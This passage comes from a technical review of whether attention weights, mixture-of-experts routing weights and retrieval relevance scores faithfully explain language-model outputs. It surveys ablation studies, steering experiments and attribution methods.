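| In context | −3.9 | −4.0 | −4.1 | −4.07 | −3.93 |

In both networks, "waste" could be the word that makes the review negative. But in the second, its influence has already spread to the other hidden states, so shuffling the weights changes almost nothing. When a shuffling test finds no effect, the highlighted word may still have been important, but the weight on its position was not the reason.

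### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak agreement with other measures convincing but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights with numbers chosen separately for each text, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce them. The search was also easy, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and many weightings of 179 hidden states give the same single score.

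"Attention is not not Explanation" also makes the broader objection that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. Finding another set of weights that gives the same output therefore does not rule out the first set as an explanation. This is a good answer to the adversarial search, which shows only that some very different weights would have worked. It is less convincing against the shuffling, because if almost any weights give the same output, the original ones had little causal influence on the result, even though they took part in the computation.

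Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs that chose between two classes. The simplest set all the attention weights to the same value. A model that performs as well this way does not need attention, so shuffling its weights reveals little. With equal weights, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for recognising diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They therefore dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

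They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were surprisingly stable on short sentences from film reviews. They already varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable.

In a third test, they gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that processed each word without context. The fourth trained a complete adversarial model on each dataset to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Such models did exist. With no loss of F1, their weights reached an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the originals, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap at all. That was less extreme than the per-text search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave weights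 from adversarial models to the simpler network as well, with these F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

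The original weights helped on all four datasets, and the adversarial ones were worse than equal weights on two. The trained weights therefore mark words that carry information about the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, so the BiLSTM could put high weights on informative words and still give the same answer with the weights shuffled, as the network in the second row of the made-up example does.

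Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, also questioned the adversarial training. A model that learns to copy another's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention. A large divergence between the two models' attention weights does not show whether the new weights are misleading or another good explanation.

The papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist and said this should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation". They defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations and as evidence of what a model has learned about its task. They did not contest the finding that attention agrees only weakly with the effects of deleting words, which is the most relevant result for someone asking which words caused a particular output. All these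 findings come from small classifiers with one or two attention layers, and most concern recurrent networks.

Some researchers responded by changing how models are trained. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word, so that the attention weight on a position would be more informative about the word there. They reported that this made attention a more credible explanation. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. On their sentiment task, this brought attention into line with the words the model relied on and raised performance by 4 to 8 points. Neither approach helps with interpreting the weights of an existing model.

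### What transformers add

A transformer spreads information between positions at every layer, so by the middle of the network the hidden state at "cat" may contain information from much of the sentence. Transformers also have many sets of attention weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 1,024 attention weights for every pair of positions. People often average them, but heads do different jobs, and an average can hide the few heads that matter for an answer.

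Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. When a head has nothing useful to fetch, it can put its weight on the sink with little effect, provided that the sink's value vector is small. As with experts, a large weight on a short vector adds little. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a later word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3, yet the heat map shows the first token as seven times as important.

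Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector corrects this, but neither attention weights nor lengths have a sign, so a heat map cannot distinguish an input that supported the answer from one that counted against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input with the highest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rose, the input had counted against the answer, and they recorded a violation.

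Raw attention failed the test in 28 per cent of cases on news articles, 31 per cent on Yelp reviews and 40 per cent on questions about images. Correcting for vector length did not solve the problem. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the failures to between 2 and 6 per cent on the same three datasets. But the gradient requires an extra backward pass through the network, so the result is no longer a number the system had already computed. Failures also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their models, which suggests the problem may be worse in large transformers. Standard measures of faithfulness barely detected the problem, because they remove many inputs at once and so hide an error about the top-ranked input.

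Two experiments found that averaged attention was uninformative about behaviour in language models. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models were told not to use a particular word. When the word was hardest to avoid, it drew 1.1 per cent of the attention if the model broke the instruction and 1.2 per cent if it obeyed. The words "do not" drew 0.6 per cent either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that drew the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third for attention. That comparison covers only 36 matched cases and a single layer. Both experiments averaged attention over heads, so they do not rule out an informative signal in particular heads.

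### Fitting attention to measured effects

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, looked for that signal. Earlier work had found that averaged attention identified the influential parts of a prompt well for some language models and very badly for others. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s), summed over all layers l and heads h,

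where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head.

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 example prompts with the model's answers. For each prompt, they hid a random half of the tokens from the model 32 times, recording each time how probable the original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients, which convert attention weights into token scores, until the summed scores of the visible tokens tracked those probabilities as closely as possible.

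Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with up to eight billion parameters. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It roughly matched a method that runs at least 32 fresh ablations for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general-purpose prompts worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand. When the researchers used the scores to cut less important passages from prompts with many distractors, the models' answers improved.

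Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, one for each ablation. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. A method that runs 32 ablations per answer would use as much computation after about 2,000 answers, but each model needs its own coefficients. The scores are also additive, so they handle duplicated facts no better than the regression did on the two shop pages. Within that limit, AT2 shows that attention in these transformers contains information about causal influence that a plain average can lose.

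### Speech and images

An interpretation of attention weights can pass a test in one setting and fail in another, which matters to anyone who wants to extend it to tool definitions or to detecting injected instructions. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, found both results in the same trained model, which detects fake voice recordings (synthetic speech or replayed recordings of real people). The model uses attention to combine hand-designed acoustic measurements with thirteen layers of a large speech network, and the weights seem to show which layers it relies on.

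Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and measured the rise in the error rate. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of +0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is indistinguishable from zero. Both figures are imprecise because there were only thirteen layers, and the approximate 95 per cent intervals run from 0.1 to 0.9 and from −0.7 to 0.3. The results are therefore modest evidence that attention tracks influence for replayed recordings, and they leave the question open for synthetic speech.

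A separate intervention suggests a reason for the difference. Removing this attention step's entire contribution raised the error rate on replayed recordings from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent. For synthetic speech, the attention map therefore described a part of the model that slightly worsened performance, but the map did not show this. The map was almost identical when Won recomputed it on resampled recordings, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, so a map can be highly reproducible without being faithful.

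Models that answer questions about images can hallucinate even when their attention to the image is high. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) report such cases in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, contradicting the common explanation that these models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model, whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The bat was not there, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. Total attention to the image stayed high while the wrong answer formed, and peaked at the layer that produced it.

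Cao and colleagues then took a set of questions on which a model hallucinated and worked out which answer each layer favoured. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer only 7.7 per cent of the time, while the layer whose attention varied most smoothly across neighbouring parts of the image did so 43 per cent of the time. These figures cover only questions the model got wrong, so they do not measure how often the smoothest layer would favour a wrong answer when the model was right. On a yes-or-no question that the model got wrong, any layer that disagrees with the final answer is right. Cao and colleagues reduced hallucinations by finding the layer with the most uneven attention and counteracting its preferences in the final logits. The pattern is therefore useful for choosing a layer, but because they altered the logits and not the attention, the result does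 not establish that uneven attention causes the errors.

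## Routing weights in mixture-of-experts models

A router weights experts much as an attention head weights positions, but it also chooses which experts run, and this choice matters far more than the weights. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested the effect of each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that runs eight of its 256 experts in each layer for each token. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. It rose by 49.7 per cent when they kept the router's choices but gave all eight experts equal weights, and by 1,667 per cent when they ran eight random experts instead. Someone explaining an output usually wants to know which of the eight experts mattered, but the only information about that in a routing log is the weights, which affected perplexity much less than the choice of experts did.

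### What determines a routing weight

The router stores one vector for each expert, and the inner product of that vector with the hidden state is the expert's score. Training shapes these vectors to improve predictions, but usually also to even out the experts' workload. The standard load-balancing term is

N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Every expert has some probability for every token, so this term adjusts every router vector on every token, including tokens the expert never processes.

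Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two models of a billion parameters each that differed only in how they balanced the workload across experts. With the load-balancing term, the router vectors of different experts had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the layer, where 1 means the same direction. With DeepSeek-V3-style corrections, the average was 0.13 to 0.32. Similar vectors give similar scores, so scores contain less information about which expert suits a token when the model is trained with the load-balancing term.

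Selecting the top few experts and rescaling their weights hides how little probability the router gave them. In Chen and Yao's model, the highest-scoring expert gets on average 0.046 of the router's probability, and the eight selected experts together get 0.182. The model rescales those eight to sum to one, so the log shows the top expert's 0.046 as about 0.25. The routing weights also leave out the shared expert, which this model scales with a separate gate. The gate's average value is 0.15 to 0.18, depending on the type of layer, and rises to 0.405 in the last layer.

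Training also never compares the chosen experts with the alternatives, because it computes the loss only for the experts that ran. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison after training in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They took correct maths solutions written by Qwen3-30B-A3B and, at each token, tried 32 other sets of eight experts in place of the eight chosen in the last layer. They drew these sets from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts and measured the probability of the solution's next token under each set. For 78.7 per cent of tokens the choice hardly mattered, since the alternatives gave the next token an average probability above 0.9.

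On the hardest 6.9 per cent of tokens, the best of the 33 sets gave a probability of 60.6 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for the router's own choice. Part of this gap comes from picking the best set with hindsight, so the rankings are a fairer guide. The router's set was among the top ten on 36.7 per cent of these tokens, compared with 30.3 per cent by chance. The router's order among its leading candidates therefore contained very little information about which of them would help on hard tokens. In the last layer of OLMoE, the top-ten figure was considerably higher, at 59.0 per cent.

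Earlier layers influence routing too. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced routing decisions in four models back to the components that contributed to the router's input. Earlier expert layers usually contributed more than attention layers, and some components affected routing many layers later. An expert may therefore have a high weight partly because of which experts ran before it, and removing an early expert can change the routing in later layers.

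Routing scores contain information about what happens inside an expert. Ahrac and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that an expert's neurons tended to respond more strongly when its routing score was higher. They attribute this to training, during which a router vector and its expert learn from the same tokens. A strong response inside an expert may still have little effect on the output.

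### Average statistics and single tokens

A routing log can show either an expert's average weight over a large body of text or its weight on one token. An expert with an average weight of 0.3 might have a weight of 0.05 on the token that decided an answer. Pruning methods, which delete experts to make a model smaller, have to rely on averages because they choose which experts to delete before the model sees its input.

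Engmann and colleagues tested four such averages: how often the router picks an expert, the expert's mean weight when it is active, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They used five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 combinations of statistic and layer, each tested on 200 tokens. At every token, they compared removing the highest-ranked active expert with removing the lowest-ranked. They counted a result only if it passed both a t-test with a Bonferroni correction and a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and so depends less on a few extreme tokens.

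None of the 60 combinations passed, and the largest effect size was 0.222. Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by their actual weights on each token. This worked in one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where d was 0.231 (interval 0.09 to 0.37).

Averaging the effect sizes in their tables shows a weak pattern behind these verdicts:

| Experts ranked by | Layers with a positive effect | Average d |
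|---|---|---|
| How often the router picks them | 10 of 15 | 0.03 |
| Average size of activations | 14 of 15 | 0.06 |
| Variation in activations | 12 of 15 | 0.06 |
| Mean weight when active | 8 of 15 | 0.01 |
| Weight on the token itself | 13 of 15 | 0.08 |

Of the 60 effects for averages, 44 are positive. This looks more like a slight real relationship than noise, although Engmann and colleagues interpret the mixed signs as noise. The results are not independent, so a simple calculation of the odds would mislead. The contrast between the last two rows would also be expected if the weight on a token contained some information that averaging removes. The weights are still poor explanations, because with a d of 0.08 and roughly bell-shaped differences, the expert with the highest weight would matter more than the one with the lowest at only about 53 per cent of tokens.

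The single success closely resembles one of the failures, an effect of 0.222 for variation in activations in Qwen's last layer. The interval for that effect, from 0.08 to 0.36, is almost the same as the interval for the accepted one. The effect passed the t-test, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The accepted result has a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for its group of tests. (The conference abstract by Engmann and colleagues gives 0.17 as the maximum for the 60 combinations, which is inconsistent with the 0.222 in the full tables.) Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence that OLMoE's last layer is different, because their separate test also found its router more informative than the others on hard tokens.

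In a further analysis of five layers of Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher average routing weights also moved the hidden state further, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.74. How far an expert moved it was much less closely related to the expert's importance at the logits, with a correlation of 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others. This suggests that routing weights are a fair guide to how much an expert changes the hidden state, but a poor guide to how much that change affects the output.

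### How much the model can lose

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with the highest weight, at 500 tokens. The average rise in loss was:

| Experts removed, out of eight | Layers 0 to 9 (largest of five tested) | Layer 15, the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 lowers the probability of the next token by about 8 per cent, and a rise of 0.431 lowers it by about 35 per cent. Even in the last layer, the median rise after removing seven experts was below 0.02. For the worst-affected 5 per cent of tokens, the rise was at least 2.633, which cuts the probability to a fourteenth or less. Removing experts therefore has almost no effect at most tokens, which leaves little for any ranking of experts to explain. A test on 200 ordinary tokens contains only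 a few where the experts have a large effect, and someone investigating a wrong answer may be looking at one of those.

Engmann and colleagues argue from these results that pruning based on routing statistics works because almost any choice of experts is harmless in the early layers. But the experiment shows redundancy in only one layer at one token, not what happens when many layers lose experts together. Chen and Yao replaced the router's choices with random experts in all 40 layers, which ruined the model's predictions.

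Pruning also differs from the audit in that it deletes an expert for every token, so the router has to use substitutes, as *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) describes. *REAP the Experts* (2025) prunes the experts that contribute least to their layer's output and reports that models keep high accuracy on a wide range of tasks. This is evidence that a model can do without the pruned experts on those tasks, but it does not show whether an expert affected a particular answer, which is what Engmann and colleagues tested.

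Even the claim about a range of tasks depends on the text used to compute the statistics. Chen and Yao ranked experts by their use on computer code and kept the top half, which retained 81.3 per cent of the routing probability on code. Keeping the top half by use on Wikipedia text retained only 38.0 per cent of the routing probability on code.

The audit has other limits that matter for current systems. Its three models are small, and each runs only a small share of its many experts. Engmann and colleagues leave open whether the averages work better in designs with a few large experts, such as Mixtral. The audit measured only next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles, so it did not test whether removing an expert changes the answer to a question.

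### Groups of experts in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues masked groups of experts in a much larger model, Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and runs eight of 128 experts per layer plus a shared one. For each of six kinds of material, they masked the 16 experts that the router favoured most on that material. A group counted as a module if masking it raised the loss on its own material above a band set by about ten random groups of 16, and raised the loss on any other material by at most a third as much. They compared languages only with other languages, and skills only with other skills.

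| Group | Rise in loss on its own material | Top of random band | Largest rise on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

Only the Arabic group passed every check. Masking it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, and Salomone and colleagues got an almost identical result when they repeated the test on the model at full numerical precision. Spanish and maths passed on the raw figures, Spanish by just 0.002, but failed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. The maths group also failed when they measured accuracy instead of loss, because masking it lowered accuracy by 0.11 on general questions as well as by 0.16 on maths. Those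 samples were very small, and the drops correspond to four of 25 maths problems and about nine of 80 general questions.

One of the six groups of experts met the strict test for a module, which concerns selectivity. In the table, five of the six groups mattered more for their own material than random groups of the same size did. Routing statistics therefore helped to find influential groups of experts, at the level of a whole kind of text.

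Heavy use across all kinds of text was a worse sign of importance. Masking the 32 experts most shared across the different kinds of text lowered accuracy on the general questions by only about 0.11, the same drop as masking the 16 maths experts. Accuracy fell gradually as more experts were masked. The 0.11 drop again rests on about nine questions out of 80.

Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control. They measured the overlap between two lists of favoured experts as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In Qwen3, the overlap was 0.60 between lists for different languages but 0.19 between language lists and task lists, so the two kinds of list were clearly distinct. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, a much smaller gap.

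The way the paper defines the groups may also be a problem. It identifies each expert by a single number, such as 30 or 86, and masks a group in every layer. This suggests that each group was the same 16 numbers in every layer, although expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next. If so, the test could easily miss a module whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

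### Experiments that found influential experts

Other researchers have changed what models produce by intervening on particular experts, which counts against treating experts as interchangeable. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran Chinese words about religion through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted which expert most often ranked first in each layer. They then raised the router's scores for those experts in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English prompts. English words about religion became 7.1 times as probable as when they raised the scores of random experts, but the probability of these words was still below 1 per cent, so the text hardly changed.

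Experts linked to formatting visibly affected the output. When Athmaram and colleagues routed a colon in Python code to the experts that normally process colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9 to 79 per cent. When they used random experts instead, the share was 2 per cent.

They also varied the weight of the promoted experts. At 0.42, a typical weight for the top expert, the religion experts made religious words 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, they had no detectable effect. Random experts did not raise the probability of religious words at any weight tested. The weight therefore determined the size of the effect, while its direction depended on which experts were promoted.

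These interventions show that the experts are enough to push the output in a certain direction. When Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert that the router had chosen without intervention, the probability of religious words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a matched expert, with an interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.24. They found no reliable sign that the model needed that expert. The effect of promoting religion experts also varied between models, from 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

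Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for "driver experts", whose routing scores have an especially large effect on the output. They altered each expert's score slightly and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering the drivers' scores reduced accuracy on school maths problems by 5 to 9 percentage points, and raising those scores increased accuracy by up to 2 points.

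This is evidence that some experts matter, but Hu and colleagues found the drivers by intervening, so it does not show that routing weights could have identified them. They also report no comparison with random experts, so part of the drop may come from disturbing any expert. On the maths problems, raising the drivers and raising a separately defined set of "domain experts" gave identical accuracies in each of the three models, so either the two sets largely overlapped or the table contains an error.

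The clearest control over single experts comes from models designed for it. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Command A+. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and each expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back. The router selects experts by cosine similarity, so each expert has a position that researchers can inspect. Pushing the routing towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts. Ordinary routers allowed comparable steering, so cosine routing mainly makes the experts easier to find.

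Blocking a single expert lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7 per cent and of place names by 23.2 per cent, but had almost no effect on numbers or on connecting words such as "moreover". Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the two failures to the router rarely choosing those experts on the test prompts. Their control, in which blocking a random expert changed nothing, is weaker for the same reason, since a random expert out of 1,024 would seldom have been active anyway. A fairer control would block another expert that was active on the prompt.

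In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that whole experts are a good unit for interpretation. They measured an expert's activity by its routing weight multiplied by the length of its output vector, rather than by the routing weight alone. They then collected the texts where this activity was highest and had a language model describe what the texts had in common. The resulting labels are narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

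To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 experts in OLMoE and wrote 20 sentences for each in which its label predicted it would promote a particular word. In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so almost any expert that ran would meet this standard. The result shows that the labels predict when the router selects an expert, and in the control sentences the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time. The method calculates each expert's direct contribution to the logits without removing anything, so what the paper calls "causal attribution" does not measure causal influence in the sense used here.

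### One expert, many topics

Labels such as "the medical expert" can also mislead because an expert may have many unrelated jobs. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert serves a union of fine-grained features. A language model has to handle far more kinds of text than it has experts in a layer, so each expert must handle several. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated kinds can share an expert with less interference because they seldom occur together. Load balancing may also give experts unrelated jobs, since it spreads the tokens of one subject over many experts.

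They tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its features should fall into one cluster. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. One expert responded to medical conditions and to electronic components.

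A single cluster is a demanding standard, because a subject as broad as medicine could cover several of the 50 clusters. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have split up related features that several experts share. But the gap between one cluster and eleven is wide, and descriptions built from many features also predicted routing better. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "active" scores 0.26, these descriptions scored 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.31 for descriptions produced by Herbst and colleagues' method. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.49 and 0.38.

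The two accounts conflict less than these scores suggest. Herbst and colleagues describe the texts on which an expert contributes most, so their label may correctly describe its strongest role but leave out its others. Other work also finds several roles within one expert. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), different subjects use different neurons inside the same expert, to a degree that routing alone does not explain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that experts do specialise, but that nobody should expect the divisions to match human categories unless training specifically encourages it.

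A sequence of experts may be easier to label than a single one. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) grouped tokens that used the same experts in nine successive layers of gpt-oss-20b, and found groups with a clear common meaning, such as words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in English, Chinese and Spanish. However, a label for a sequence still describes when its experts run and does not measure how much the output depends on them.

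Someone reading a log can mistake a plausible story for the cause of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives bad advice about a drug, and the log shows a high weight for an expert that researchers have labelled "medical conditions". The reader might attribute the advice to that expert, but it may have run because of its other role, contributed little, or contributed something that the other seven experts also supplied.

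### A check for open-weight models

Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can test whether its routing weights explain a particular output. The tester generates the answer once and keeps it fixed, then picks the token that states the decision, such as "fourteen" in the shop assistant's answer about returns. At the position where the model predicts that token, the tester records the active experts and their weights in every layer. The tester then sets one expert's output to zero at that position, lets the later layers run normally, including their routers, and records the change in the token's log-probability.

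If the weights are a good explanation, removing experts with larger weights should lower the log-probability more. Shuffling the weights among the active experts of each layer shows how strong a relationship could arise by chance. The comparison is also worth repeating with each weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector, which requires no extra runs. Removing the four highest-weighted experts together, and then the four lowest-weighted, helps reveal redundancy. The test covers only one position. Experts that processed earlier words, such as the text of the old forum post, may also have influenced the answer, but testing each further position requires its own set of runs.

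Removing each active expert in turn takes 384 runs for one token in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with eight active experts each. Testing only the highest-weighted and lowest-weighted expert in each layer takes 96. A broader test like the one by Engmann and colleagues, with 200 tokens in each of five layers, needs about 2,000 ablated runs plus the runs on the intact model. For OLMoE, with 1.3 billion active parameters and passages of 1,000 tokens, this test takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or a few minutes on a modern data-centre GPU. Salomone and colleagues needed less than 30 hours on one such GPU, an Nvidia B200, for their main study of Command A+. An ablation result applies only to the tokens tested, so every new answer requires another hundred runs or more.

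## Relevance scores in retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval selects documents much as a router selects experts, but the standard design does not weight each document's contribution by its relevance score. The score can affect the answer only through which documents enter the prompt and in what order. Neither the selection nor the order shows which documents changed the answer.

### What the score decides

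In a typical system, a fast retriever scores the whole collection and keeps perhaps a hundred passages. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each passage and gives the passage a new score. The few highest-scoring passages go into the prompt. A log may therefore hold two relevance scores for the same passage, one that selected it for reranking and a later one that selected it for the prompt.

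*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much selection and order each contribute. A language model rated every candidate document from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated ones went into the prompt without their ratings. The test used 237 questions with conflicting web evidence. When the prompt had room for only three documents, accuracy was higher than with the search engine's first three, by 7.6 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 11.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. With room for ten, nearly all the candidates fitted, so the ratings could change little except the order, and the gains fell to 1.3 and 2.1 points.

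When they put the selected documents back in the search engine's order, the gain was at least as large, so selection accounts for most of the benefit. The benefit isn't guaranteed, since with room for five documents Mistral-7B did 2.1 points worse on the same questions.

Order seems to matter more in longer prompts. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, reversed the ranking so that the top-ranked document came last. On 6,980 search questions, with the better of two rankers, the improvement from retrieval fell from 9.2 to 6.1 per cent with fifteen documents, but only from 9.2 to 8.5 per cent with two. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because the search engine's order is already reasonable and they never tested a reversed ranking.

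Some systems pass the ranking on to the generator. Randl and colleagues stated in their prompt that the documents ran from most to least relevant. Lee and colleagues describe OpenDecoder, which feeds indicators of document quality into the generator's attention calculations. In such a system the scores remain part of the computation, so anyone interpreting them needs to know which design produced the log.

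### Relevance, utility and influence

A document is relevant if it is on the topic of the question. It has utility if it makes the answer better, and influence if it changes the answer at all. In the shop example, the returns policy and the old forum post are both relevant. If the assistant would have answered "thirty days" without any documents, the policy has no utility on its own, because the answer was already right. The post has negative utility, because it makes the answer worse. When both are in the prompt, only the post influences the answer, although its relevance score is lower.

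Tian and colleagues define utility by comparison with the answer the model gives without documents:

utility = (quality with documents − quality without) / quality without

Answer quality was measured by how closely the answer resembled a document that human assessors had judged relevant. On sets of 43 and 54 questions, prompts with only relevant documents improved quality by 10 to 16 per cent. Prompts with only irrelevant documents changed it by −4 to +1 per cent, so relevance clearly matters at these extremes.

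Within the range that real retrievers produce, the connection was much weaker. The correlation between the relevance of the retrieved documents and their utility was positive but small, and it shrank as the number of documents grew. Some highly relevant sets of documents brought little improvement, though no irrelevant set brought a large one. Because these correlations compare whole sets of documents across questions, even a strong one would not show which document in a particular prompt had produced the improvement.

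False passages about the right subject are also hard to filter out by relevance, because relevance does not imply truth. Lee and colleagues mixed genuine evidence for 500 quiz questions with generated passages that supported a plausible wrong answer. Selecting documents by relevance raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 41.6 to 47.8 per cent. When the added passages came from other questions instead, the same selection raised it from 71.4 to 78.2 per cent.

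Published measures define these words differently, so the formula behind a label is worth checking. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) defines a document's utility as the improvement it brings when it is the only document in the prompt, and counts any harm as zero. The forum post would therefore score zero rather than below zero. The paper defines attribution as a classifier's judgement that the document entails the answer. An answer from the generator's memory would pass this test whenever a retrieved document happened to agree with it.

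### How often generators use the top-ranked document

Randl and colleagues compared how retrievers ranked documents with how much each document influenced the generator. They gave ten documents to each of three generators, in the order chosen by one of two retrievers, and estimated each document's influence with Shapley values. They then counted how often the retriever's top-ranked document was not among the three most influential for the generator, and how often the most influential document was not in the retriever's top three. The ranges below cover the two retrievers.

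| Questions | Generator | Top-ranked document largely ignored (%) | Most influential document ranked low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (single facts) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5–77.5 | 76.0–83.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0–74.5 | 79.0–79.5 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 40.5–41.5 | 31.5–38.5 |
| TREC CAsT (conversational) | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0–40.0 | 30.0–36.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0–35.0 | 33.0–36.0 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 45.0–47.0 | 40.0–48.0 |
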